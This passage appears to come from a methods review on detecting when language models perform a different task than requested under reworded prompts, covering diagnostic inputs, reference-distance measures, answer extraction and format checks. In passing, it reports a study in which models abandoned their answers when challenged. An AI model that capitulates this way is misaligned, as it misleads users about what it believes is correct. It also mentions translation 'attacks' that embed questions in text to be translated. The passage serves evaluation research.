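Dubformer did as well as GPT-4 by the question-mark rule, but the language check found that none of its outputs were in Russian, as one would expect if it had copied the English questions. The rule also misses some translations. If the judge was right, at least 23 per cent of TSU-HITs's outputs were translations without a final question mark. Almost all of CycleL's outputs were in Russian and ended with a question mark, but the judge accepted only about 3 per cent of its outputs as translations, apparently because the rest weren't the questions in the source.

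Errors like those on TSU-HITs are a particular danger in paraphrase experiments. If one wording leads a model to drop its final punctuation, the rule will wrongly count this as a change of task. Experimenters who use a surface rule should therefore read samples of both passing and failing outputs under each wording.

A more elaborate rule compares the output with the input. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) match the words of a translation to those of its source and look for runs of two or three words in the translation that have no match. Such a run may be a comment or something the model invented. The rule misses single-word additions, but a lower threshold would flag too many good translations in which an occasional word has no counterpart.

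### Inputs that separate the candidate tasks

To identify which task a model performed, the experimenter needs diagnostic inputs, for which each candidate task requires a different output. "Berlin" is not diagnostic for translation into German, because translating it and copying it both give "Berlin". The experimenter lists the candidate tasks, works out what each would produce, runs the model, and checks which task its outputs fit.

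Take the instruction to give the longer of two words, which Mizrahi and colleagues tested. A model might instead name the larger of the two things, or just repeat the first word or the last. No single pair of words can separate four tasks, because there are only two possible answers, but four pairs can:

| Words shown | Longer word | Larger thing | First word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train, caterpillar | caterpillar | train | train | caterpillar |
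| caterpillar, train | caterpillar | train | caterpillar | train |
| ant, crocodile | crocodile | crocodile | ant | crocodile |
| crocodile, ant | crocodile | crocodile | crocodile | ant |

Any two columns differ in at least two rows, so a single wrong answer can't turn one column into another. It can still leave the model's answers equally close to two columns, so a real experiment would use many pairs of each kind. The experiment would also have to assume that the model performs the same task throughout, because the evidence is in the sequence of answers rather than any single one.

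The table also shows why the experimenter must list the candidates beforehand. Without the right-hand column, a model that always repeats the last word would look like one that tries to give either the longer word or the larger thing and gets half the answers wrong.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, give the method a formal definition. They showed models sixteen labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, every text with label 1 was a positive film review and every text with label 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. They then tested the model on 1,200 texts, such as positive restaurant reviews, for which the two rules *h*₁ and *h*₂ always disagree:

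h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for every test input x

With only two labels, each of the model's choices agrees with exactly one rule, so the two rates of agreement add up to 1.

The researchers also tried stating the rule they wanted in the instructions. When they asked text-davinci-002 to use an alternative feature, such as the length of a review or its final punctuation mark, its agreement with that feature rose from 30.5 to 54.7 per cent on average, but almost half of its labels still matched the other rule. An ordinary accuracy score on mixed inputs would have hidden this pattern. The model is now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

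It would be a mistake to read 54.7 per cent as an on-task rate, though. With two labels and two rules, every error at one task is a correct answer at the other. If a model is equally good at both, with on-task accuracy *c*, its agreement with the requested rule on these inputs is

p·c + (1 − p)·(1 − c)

An agreement of 0.70 could mean that the model always performs the requested task and gets 70 per cent right, or that it performs the requested task 70 per cent of the time and makes no mistakes. Inputs on which the rules agree separate these cases, because the share of correct labels on them is the model's accuracy, *c*, whichever task it performs. Suppose a model scores 0.90 when the rules agree and 0.66 when they disagree. Then *p*, the share of the time it performs the requested task, is (0.66 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.70. This assumes that both kinds of input are equally hard. Where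 the task allows it, inputs with many possible outputs are better, because a mistake on one task rarely produces the right answer to another.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark of ambiguous classification tasks. Its sentences come from templates and have two features each. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. A person or model sees two labelled sentences that don't settle which feature determines the label, and must then label a third sentence X or Y. The accompanying instruction either names the feature or withholds it. When the instruction named the feature, people made no errors in five of the six tasks. The largest models trained on human feedback came close, and the other models did poorly. When the instruction withheld the feature, people and many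 models scored about 50 per cent, as expected from guessing.

Some older models scored lower because they gave answers, such as Z, that were outside the permitted set. Si and colleagues could not have observed this, since they recorded whichever of the two labels the model assigned a higher probability. An experimenter who wants to know which task a model performed should let it write freely, because an answer outside the set is also evidence about the task.

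*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) applies the idea to the examples in the prompt instead of the test inputs. For each task, it uses the same test questions with two pools of examples, one that leaves the task ambiguous and one that identifies it. Accuracy was consistently higher with the identifying examples. Some of the errors with the ambiguous examples were therefore probably attempts at another task, though accuracy alone can't show which one.

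Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they compare only two tasks at a time, whereas a vague request may fit many. Diagnostic inputs are also unusual by design. A pair in which the longer word names the smaller thing can cause a confusion that most pairs don't, so the on-task rate may be lower on such pairs than on ordinary ones.

### Distance to a reference output for each task

Open-ended tasks such as translation have no single correct output. An experimenter can therefore prepare a reference output for each candidate task on the same input, measure how far the model's output is from each reference, and assign the output to the task whose reference is nearest.

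In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) recognised the task from the output of models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks such as "turn on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate". All ten take place in the same scene, so only the instruction shows which one to do. For each test case, they gave the model a paraphrased instruction and recorded the short burst of movement it produced. They then gave it each of the ten original instructions, with exactly the same view of the scene, and recorded those movements as references.

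Each movement *a* is a list of numbers. Yin and Zhang subtract the average movement μ and scale the result to length one:

ā = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖,  D(a, b) = ‖ā − b̄‖

The distance *D* between two movements depends only on the directions in which they depart from the average, not on the size of the departures. It is 0 when the directions are the same and 2 when they are opposite. A paraphrase counts as a hit if its movement is nearer to the reference for the requested task than to any of the other nine references. By chance, this would happen 10 per cent of the time.

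All three models' hit rates were well above chance and higher than their success rates on the paraphrased tasks. Kitagawa's formula roughly divides each drop in success if we treat the hit rate as *p* and set *p* to 1 under the original wording, because those outputs serve as the references. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Success, original wording | Success, paraphrased | Nearest to the requested task | Drop from lower p | Drop from lower c |
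|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.8 | 67.5 | 27 | 24 |
| SmolVLA | 72.0 | 4.5 | 51.6 | 20 | 48 |
| π0.5 | 93.0 | 73.6 | 94.1 | 5 | 14 |

SmolVLA almost never completed a paraphrased task, but about half of its movements were closer to the right task than to any other, so most of its drop in success seems to come from poor execution. Yin and Zhang conclude, more cautiously, that a complete loss of the task can't explain the failures.

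The division is only approximate, because the hit rates and success rates may come from different episodes and a hit concerns one burst of movement, not the whole attempt. Four of the ten tasks move the bowl, each to a different place, so a burst of movement towards the bowl could belong to more than one of them. The references are also the model's own outputs, and SmolVLA failed 28 per cent of the time under the original wording, so some of its references were probably failed attempts. In a small trial on a real robot, VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction. Its references would then have been practically identical, and the nearest one would not have shown which task it was performing.

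Text is usually weaker evidence of the task than movement is. Movements towards different objects point in different directions, but a translation of a question and an answer to it share a subject and many words. That is how the answer about Australian films scored higher than the good translation. Similarly, a summary of Ms Hale's letter and a reply to it would both mention kettles, breakage and a refund, and much of their similarity would come from the letter rather than the task.

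It helps to compare the output with reference answers as well as a reference translation, since a true answer should resemble the reference answers even more than it resembles the translation. Miceli-Barone and Sun count how often an output is closer to the translation, but the result depends heavily on how they measure closeness. For the commercial online systems, averaged over all language pairs, the judge labelled 91 per cent of outputs as translations of plain questions. With chrF++, a score based mainly on short sequences of characters, 93 per cent were closer to the translation, compared with only 70 per cent with BLEU.

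CycleL shows another weakness of the method, since even the nearest reference may be unlike the output. By BLEU, 71 per cent of its Russian outputs were closer to the translation than to the answers, but its overall BLEU score against the translations was 1.7, so the outputs resembled neither. An experimenter should therefore set a minimum similarity and leave outputs below it unassigned. Miceli-Barone and Sun also computed such thresholds.

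Reference comparison can still catch mistakes that a more sophisticated method makes. In one of the attacks, the text to translate included a sample question with its answer, so a faithful translation had to contain an answer. ONLINE-B, a commercial system, scored 84.9 BLEU against the reference translations into Russian, and every one of its outputs was closer to the translation than to the answers. The judge labelled none of them translations and 74 per cent of them answers, though text that close to the reference could hardly be anything but a translation.

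### Reconstructing the request

One can also ask a language model what request an output appears to answer. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) show a model a response without the instruction that produced it, and prompt it to "Infer a single instruction that would most plausibly generate the given response." They then score the inferred instruction by how many words it shares with the real one. They designed this method, FLIP, to rate responses during training, but it also tests whether the output fits the request.

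FLIP was tested with thirteen small models on a benchmark where the model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25 per cent. On the questions that test whether a response stays on topic, FLIP averaged 59.6 per cent, while the best of three methods in which the same models judged the responses directly averaged 27.3 per cent. On questions about factual accuracy and mathematics, FLIP averaged about 28 and 27 per cent, hardly better than guessing. This is almost an advantage in a measure of *p*, which shouldn't depend on whether the answer is right, though it would be a serious fault in a general measure of quality. FLIP was also no better than guessing at detecting breaches of precise instructions, so it can't replace a format check.

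However, an output can stay on topic while performing the wrong task, as the apology to Ms Hale does. Counting the words shared by the inferred and original instructions would also be a poor test. If a model reads the apology and infers "Answer this complaint in one sentence", that instruction shares five of its six words with "Summarise this complaint in one sentence" and scores 0.83 out of 1. If the model reads a good summary and infers "Condense the customer's letter into a single line", the score is 0. For this purpose, it would be better to assign each instruction to a task type and check whether the types match.

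A similar method is in wide use for systems that look up documents before they answer a question. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, have a model write several questions that the answer might be answering. They then compare the meaning of each with that of the real question *q*, using lists of numbers as Li and colleagues did, and average the similarities:

answer relevance = (1/n) · Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

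According to the Ragas documentation, the Response Relevancy metric generates three questions by default and does not evaluate factual accuracy.

Es and colleagues compared pairs of answers and found that the Ragas answer relevance metric's choice matched that of human annotators 78 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent when ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 10. But the researchers produced the less relevant answers by asking ChatGPT to answer incompletely, so the 78 per cent shows how well the metric detects incomplete answers, not answers to a different request. The example on Ragas' *Answer Relevance* page has the same problem. A system is asked where France is and what its capital is, and gets a low score for giving only the location. Its answer is incomplete, but the score alone can't distinguish that from a change of task.

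Later comparisons with human ratings don't establish how well the metric would detect task substitution. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) reports that scores from the Ragas software conflicted with those of human experts and were hard to interpret. *ragR* (2026) found closer agreement in three experiments with 30 questions each, but in two of them the annotators rated every answer fully relevant, so there were no off-task answers to detect. The metric's average scores in those two experiments were 0.95 and 0.88, which suggests that a score slightly below 1 is not evidence of a change of task.

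Research on recovering hidden prompts shows how much an output can reveal about its request. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) gives the example of a model that outputs "Bogota", which might suggest that the prompt asked for the capital of Colombia. The prompt could equally have asked for the country's largest city. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues explain in *PTP* (2026) that one prompt can lead to many responses and many prompts can lead to the same response. Short outputs are the worst case. Wang and colleagues left out a set of one-word answers because their method can't handle them, and they also left out refusals of unsafe requests. Excluding one-word answers is a serious restriction because many paraphrase experiments ask for a one-word label.

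It helps to show the inferring model the input too. "BILLING" on its own could be almost anything, but next to a complaint about an overcharge it is fairly clearly a label. Similarly, when a system has standing instructions as well as a user message, Wang and colleagues supply the message and infer only the instructions. One could also pool several outputs from the same prompt wording. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) reconstructs a prompt from five outputs, where an earlier method needed 64. But pooling gives one answer for the whole set, so if a model labels 85 complaints and replies to 15, the reconstructed request will probably mention only labelling.

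### Building a label set

Each output needs exactly one label, whichever method assigns it, or the counts won't add up to the number of outputs. The experimenter starts from the list of plausible tasks, uses a small trial run to find any that are missing, and finalises the list before labelling the main outputs. A labeller can still answer yes or no for each task, as suggested earlier for outputs that do two things, and those answers then determine the single label.

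Three more labels cover the remaining cases. "Both" is for outputs that perform the requested task and another one. "None" is for outputs that attempt no task, with a note of whether the model refused, asked a question or wrote nothing usable. "Other" is for tasks missing from the list, including any combination of unrequested tasks. If many "other" outputs are of the same kind, the experimenter should add that type to the list and relabel the outputs under every wording.

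Vasileva and Sim collected outputs from commercial translation work that illustrate the boundaries between labels. One model declined to translate a sentence because it contained profanity, which counts as "none". Another, given "1/3" to put into Japanese, wrote that a fraction needs no translation and then offered a Japanese version with an explanation, which counts as "both" if explaining is on the list. A third began with "Certainly!" and an introductory phrase, but its output is still a translation, and the extra words are a matter of format and scope. A Dutch sentence about a missile programme also counts as a translation, although the model made an error by inserting the name of North Korea.

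Existing schemes often categorise outputs differently because they are meant to find unusable translations, not to measure *p*. Vasileva and Sim put the refusal and the annotated fraction in the same category. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) groups refusals with irrelevant text and output in the wrong language. According to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, researchers at Alibaba distinguish "instruction detachment", where a model translates into the wrong language or not at all, from adding or omitting content. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a judge model rates each output and separately flags those that are in the wrong language or contain no translation. The last two schemes usefully separate some off-task outputs from poor translations, but a scheme can't yield a substitution rate unless it counts refusals separately.

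The labels then go into a table of requested against performed tasks. Suppose the shop gives a model 100 complaints under two wordings of a request for a summary and two wordings of a request for a department label:

| Requested task | Summary | Reply | Label | Both | None | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, original wording | 95 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Summary, reworded | 74 | 19 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
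| Label, original wording | 1 | 2 | 95 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Label, reworded | 3 | 15 | 79 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If "both" counts as on-task, *p* falls from 0.97 to 0.78 for summaries and from 0.95 to 0.80 for labels. The model attempted no task in 2 per cent of cases under every wording, so refusals and blanks explain none of the fall. For both tasks, nearly all of the fall came from the model replying to the customer instead. The shop could therefore try telling the model not to write to the customer, which it would have had no reason to try if it had only the two values of *p*.

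## Checking format separately from content

The shop's table of requested and performed tasks counts every output in the "Label" column the same, whether it is the bare word BILLING, a sentence that names the billing department, or a JSON object with a missing bracket. All three have the right task type, but a scoring program may accept only the bare word. A rewording that changes only the form of the answers can therefore lower the accuracy figure. To find out whether it did, an experimenter has to check the form of each output separately from its content and know how the scoring program extracts an answer from the text.

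### Extracting an answer from text

Most programs that score written answers first extract an answer from the output, usually with a regular expression (a pattern such as "the words 'Final answer:' followed by a number"), and then compare it with the stored answer. A correct output can fail at either step.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how often pattern-based scoring fails to find an answer and how often it finds a correct answer but marks it wrong. They tested 36 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks, telling each model to end its output with "Final answer:" and the answer. They then compared the pattern-based scores with those of a judge model that agreed with human annotators 97.5 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems, pattern-based scoring understated the accuracy of Llama-3 70B by 30.4 points, 29.0 of which came from outputs where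 the program could not find an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points. The program nearly always found an answer in these outputs, and 23.3 of the points came from correct answers it failed to match to the reference answer. As a result, Qwen-3 32B fell almost 18 places in the ranking.

An answer that the scorer can't read lowers the score only if it was correct. Over 60 per cent of Llama-3 70B's mathematics outputs were in the wrong format, so fewer than half of them can have contained a correct answer. A model can also follow the format instruction and still be scored unfairly. The Gemma-3 models almost always used the requested format when answering questions about a passage, yet pattern scoring still lowered their scores by between 12 and 31 points, often because their answers were wordier than the reference answers.

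Experimenters can extract answers from more outputs by adding fallback patterns. For a set of school mathematics problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a program that looks for four patterns in order: a number after a row of hash signs, a number in a typeset box, a number after "the answer is", and finally the last standalone number. It left fewer than 0.1 per cent of outputs unreadable. But a search for the last number will nearly always find something. From "Anna pays £18 for the 3 tickets", it would extract 3, even if the answer is 18. A low share of unreadable outputs is therefore weak evidence that the program read the right part of the text.

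Extraction errors do more harm in a paraphrase experiment when they are more common under some wordings than others. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, used translation as the rewording and found that these errors were much more common in some languages than in others. They gave models 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6 per cent in English but only 80.0 per cent in French, which looks like a weakness in French reasoning.

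The scoring program, which is widely used and comes from the data-science site Kaggle, looked for the word for "Answer" in the relevant language, deleted any commas after it, took the last number and dropped zeros from the end of a decimal. This correctly turns the English "2,000" into 2000. But an answer in French may use a dot to separate thousands, and the program treated "2.000" as a decimal and shortened it to 2. It would also have turned a price of "18,00" into 1800.

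Peter and colleagues wrote a more tolerant program that handled these conventions and converted Bengali numerals. On the same questions, GPT-5's French score rose from 80.0 to 90.0, while its English score stayed at 97.6. Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score rose from 45.2 to 86.4. The error had also distorted comparisons between models. Correcting it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5 in French from 8.4 points to 1.2.

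Extraction explained only part of the French gap. Some translated questions differed in meaning from the English ones, and correcting these and a few faulty English originals brought GPT-5's French score to 98.4. A paraphrase experiment can go wrong in the same two ways. The scorer may suit one wording better than another, or the rewording may change the question.

### Scoring the options without an output

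For multiple-choice questions, researchers often avoid extraction altogether. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a program can calculate how probable each answer option is without having the model write anything. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, set out the standard method, known as log-likelihood scoring. Given a question *q* and options *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the program chooses

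ŷ = argmaxᵢ f(log P(aᵢ | q))

Here log P(aᵢ | q) is the sum of the log probabilities of the option's tokens, and *f* optionally adjusts for length, because every extra token lowers the sum. The method takes little compute and always produces a choice.

Choosing the label with the highest probability always produces an answer, so this method can't measure the on-task rate *p*. Suppose a new wording makes a model almost certain to begin its output with "Dear". The model might give DELIVERY a probability of 0.002 and BILLING a probability of 0.001. The program would record DELIVERY, and mark it correct if the complaint was about a delivery, even though the model would almost always have written a letter if allowed to write. Nobody would find this out, because there is no output to read afterwards.

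Log-likelihood scores also depend on how the options are phrased. Janeiro and colleagues trained one small English model on ordinary text and another on the same text, reworded by translating it into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, the first model got 44.5 per cent and the second 40.1 per cent under standard scoring.

Their remedy, ParaEval, has another language model write about five paraphrases of every option, and then scores each option by its most probable version:

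ŝᵢ = maxⱼ log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q)

With ParaEval, the second model scored slightly higher, at 42.7 per cent against 41.5. On a set of easy science questions, the first model's lead shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. The models generally favoured short, standard phrases, such as "Streak test" over "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". The researchers found similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

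They also tried replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase. Accuracy rose by about 8 to 14 points according to their results section, or 5 to 8 according to their introduction. Some of that rise comes from the test itself, because the correct option gets several chances at a high probability while each wrong option gets one. ParaEval treats all options alike, so it measures the effect of phrasing more fairly. But it still doesn't have the model generate text, so it would record DELIVERY for the model that was about to write a letter.

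### Four checks on each output

If the model writes an answer, an experimenter can record four things: whether the answer can be extracted from the output, whether the form is exactly as requested, whether the output meets the other constraints, and whether the content is right. Suppose the shop asks the model to output only a JSON object with two fields. One names the department, DELIVERY or BILLING, and the other copies three to eight words from the letter as evidence. Ms Hale complains that her kettles arrived broken, so the right department is DELIVERY.

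| Output | Answer extractable | Exact form | Other constraints met | Right department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requested object, with DELIVERY and five copied words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same object after "Here is the result:" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An object with DELIVERY and evidence in the model's own words | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "This is a delivery problem." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
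| The requested object, with BILLING and five copied words | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A letter apologising for the bad delivery | No | No | No | – |

Under strict scoring, only the output in the top row would pass, and the other five would get zero. To distinguish among those five, the experimenter has to run the content check even when an output fails the form check.

A program that searches the whole output for a department name would find "delivery" in the letter of apology and mark it correct. This raises *s* in the accuracy formula, the share of off-task outputs that score points. Loosening the extraction rule to avoid penalising harmless differences in form may therefore hide a change of task. It is safer to classify each output by task first, then extract answers only from those that are attempts at labelling.

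Deciding in advance what each item requires makes the checks less arbitrary. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a scheme that labels every test item with the expected form of the answer, the rule for judging it correct, and a rating from 0 to 3 of how sensitive the scorer is to small departures from that form. An experimenter can then check whether a drop in score is concentrated in the most rigidly scored items, which would suggest a problem with the form of the answers rather than their content.

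Some evaluations partly separate format from content but combine the two in their main accuracy figure. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), which tests small models on mathematics, sorts responses into correct answers, wrong answers, extraction failures and hard failures such as crashes. Its accuracy figure counts both kinds of failure as incorrect. This does no harm if the four counts appear beside the accuracy for every wording, since readers can then see which counts changed.

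A second language model can extract the answers instead of a pattern, but its extractions need checking too. For *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, researchers sampled 100 responses and had GPT-4o judge whether each extracted answer matched the response. GPT-4o flagged five. A person then read those five and ten of the others, and found one clear error and one doubtful case. In the clear error, the tested model had revised its answer partway through and the extractor had missed the revision. The paper reports extraction accuracy of 98 to 99 per cent, which is plausible, but no person read the other 85 responses. In a paraphrase experiment, the sample should include responses to every wording, because the extractor is more likely to pick up an abandoned answer when a wording leads the model to write out its reasoning.

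A format error can make the content impossible to check. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026), models translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. When a paraphrase caused a failure, it was usually because the model wrote invalid code, not because it interpreted the mathematics differently. A person can understand the answer "This is a delivery problem" even if it is in the wrong format, but code that doesn't compile may have no definite meaning to compare with the right answer. In such cases, recording the content as unknown is more accurate than recording it as wrong.

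### A format that broke while the labels held

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) applied most of these checks in a paraphrase experiment. They asked eight open-weight models, each with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, to sort 4,000 short news items into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Each output had to be a JSON object containing the label, a five-to-ten-word passage copied from the item and a list of three short copied phrases. They ran four wordings of the instruction three times each, producing 384,000 outputs, and repaired none of them.

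For each output, they recorded whether a program could extract a JSON object, whether the output contained anything else, and whether the object met all the constraints on its fields. They also compared the label with the one the model gave under the original wording, reading labels even from broken JSON if the category was clear. The table gives the results as percentages for the two models whose labels mostly stayed the same while their format broke.

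| Model and wording | JSON extractable | Nothing but JSON | Fields all valid | Same label as under original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 98.6 | 13.6 | 50.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 1 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 2 | 97.9 | 13.5 | 58.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 3 | 30.9 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 95.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 94.7 | 14.0 | 51.0 | – |
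| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 1 | 14.8 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 2 | 27.8 | 5.8 | 15.2 | 91.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 3 | 96.0 | 13.2 | 44.7 | 93.9 |

Paraphrase 1 had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B as measured by its labels, but the share of its outputs that were valid fell from half to almost zero. A study that reported only the labels would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that reported only the share of valid outputs.

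Random variation between runs can't account for the collapse. When Maiti and Chowdhury repeated the original wording, Qwen2.5-7B produced extractable JSON in all three runs for 98.4 per cent of the items. It also gave the same label in all three runs for 97.7 per cent. Agreement under paraphrase 1 was lower, at 94.1 per cent, which suggests that the rewording also changed a few labels. These agreement figures don't measure accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong label twice.

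The check for valid fields is lenient. It ignores text outside the JSON object, although all four wordings tell the model to write nothing there. Under the original wording, 50.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs had valid fields, but only 13.6 per cent consisted of JSON alone. At least 86.4 per cent therefore failed the instruction, read strictly.

Most of the other models were steadier. Mistral, Falcon3, Hermes and LFM2 produced extractable JSON at least 95 per cent of the time under every wording, and Granite fell below that only once, to 84.7 per cent. Olmo-3-7B was the exception. Its rate ranged from 14.1 to 88.6 per cent, and its labels matched those under the original wording only 20 to 35 per cent of the time. Maiti and Chowdhury take this as a sign that its decisions were unstable too. But when the original wording was repeated three times, the model gave a consistent label for only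 34.0 per cent of items, and only 38.2 per cent of its outputs contained extractable JSON. Many outputs may have had no readable label to compare. If so, we can learn little from the low agreement about how the model classified the news.

One likely reason the JSON broke is that the paraphrases did not all ask for quite the same thing. The original wording and paraphrase 2 call the three copied phrases a "list", but paraphrases 1 and 3 leave the word out. In the example the paper prints for paraphrase 1, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right label but wrote the phrases one after another, without the square brackets that JSON requires around a list. Qwen2.5-7B did badly only under the two wordings that leave out "list". Llama-3-8B doesn't fit this explanation, since it failed under paraphrase 2, which has the word, and did well under paraphrase 3, which doesn't. Broken JSON is still an error under every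 wording, because they all ask for JSON.

The other possible cause is the 150-token limit on every output. If a wording led a model to write an introduction or copy longer passages, the output could stop before the closing bracket. The label would then be readable but the JSON incomplete, as in the table. Qwen2.5-7B's printed example is short and complete, so the limit didn't cause that failure. The paper doesn't report how many outputs reached 150 tokens. Running the worst wordings again with a higher limit would show how much of the collapse the limit caused.

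### Whether a lost format is the model's failure

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies comes from how those studies scored answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored four open-weight models by log-likelihood and also had a judge model grade the models' written answers.

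On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy by log-likelihood ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four models also became more stable. The researchers measured this with the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under both templates and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

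| Benchmark | Rank correlation, log-likelihood | Rank correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The templates help explain the difference. Five of the 12 require a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]", and four label the options with numbers instead of letters. A model about to begin with "I have chosen" should give any option a low probability as its opening words. Log-likelihood scoring would then have penalised Gemma-2 for following the instruction, which may be why its score fell as low as 0.25, the score expected from guessing among four options. This is good evidence that the scoring caused most of the variation on these benchmarks. It isn't evidence that a program misread Gemma-2's answers, because log-likelihood scoring doesn't use written answers.

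A carefully written program can do as well as the judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used rules that recognise equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. This was an easier test, however, because the MATH templates differ mainly in small details, such as whether the prompt ends with "Answer:" or "Solution:", and all include worked examples that show the model what an answer should look like.

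The judge's scores can't show whether the models followed the requested format. The judge was instructed to ignore explanations, and it received only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, not the template's format instructions. Its scores could therefore have stayed steady no matter how often the models broke the format.

Correctness also varied somewhat. Three students graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for only 73 per cent of the questions, ranging from 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond to 88 per cent on SimpleQA. One deviating answer in 12 is enough to exclude a question, so fewer than 27 per cent of individual answers must have changed. But the models always output the most probable next token, which should remove random variation between runs. The wording therefore changed whether some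 answers were right, even though average accuracy barely moved. The students graded answers only as right or wrong, and had to mark ambiguous ones wrong, so their grades don't show whether the models performed a different task in any of those cases.

*ReliableEval* (2025) also found that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were substantially sensitive to wording. As Hua and colleagues argue, poor scoring can make models appear sensitive, but better scoring may not always remove the effect.

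By contrast, Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, treat the change of format as the failure, as when a model asked for a bare label starts writing conversational prose because the prompt has changed. They took 150 prompts of four task types, wrote five variants of each and tested five compact models from 2025. For prompts that called for a label or a single choice, about 22 per cent of responses to the variants contained the correct label. According to Liu and Meng, the other 78 per cent or so fell outside the set of possible answers.

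The 78 per cent is most safely read as an upper limit on the responses that fell outside the set of allowed answers, because it probably includes wrong labels too. A response of "negative" when the right label is "positive" is wrong but still within the set. Since 22 and 78 add up to 100, such responses must be part of the 78 per cent unless the models never chose a wrong label, which is hard to believe. The figure does not include correct labels wrapped in prose. The scoring rule accepts the correct label as a whole word anywhere in the output, so "The sentiment is positive" passes if the label is "positive".

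It also matters whether the variants still asked for a label and listed the possible labels, which Liu and Meng do not specify in their abstract. If the original prompt is "Is this review positive or negative? Answer in one word" and the variant is "How does this reviewer feel about the film?", then "She was bored by it" is a good answer to the variant, even though it is not one of the labels.

A paraphrase can accidentally omit part of a request. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers challenged models' answers using five sentences per type of challenge, meant to differ only in wording. The models appeared to abandon their answer 0.9 per cent of the time after one sentence, and 25 to 30 per cent of the time after three others that had left out an explicit request to reconsider. For example, when told that their friends disagreed,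 models replied that they had no friends. The researchers had counted such replies as abandoned answers, and had to grade them again to separate them from real ones.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they treat format differently. Hua and colleagues measured whether the content was right and ignored format, while Liu and Meng counted any response outside the expected answers as a failure, regardless of its content. Maiti and Chowdhury checked both content and format on the same outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, and mostly for Llama-3-8B, they found that the labels stayed stable even when the format broke. Prompt wording can therefore disrupt an answer's format while leaving its content nearly intact, and a judge that ignores format won't detect the disruption.

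The size of Liu and Meng's effect remains unexplained. Maiti and Chowdhury also looked for labels in malformed outputs, and for seven of their eight models the labels agreed at least 82 per cent of the time. All of Maiti and Chowdhury's wordings listed the four categories, and all of Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates listed the options. If Liu and Meng's variants did not list the permitted labels, that could account for much of the difference. To test this, an experimenter could run every variant twice, once as written and once with the same sentence added at the end, stating the permitted labels and the output format. If the added sentence recovered most of the missing labels, the original variants had left out part of the request, but if the labels were still missing, the models were failing to follow an instruction they had received.

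### Reporting a strict and a tolerant score

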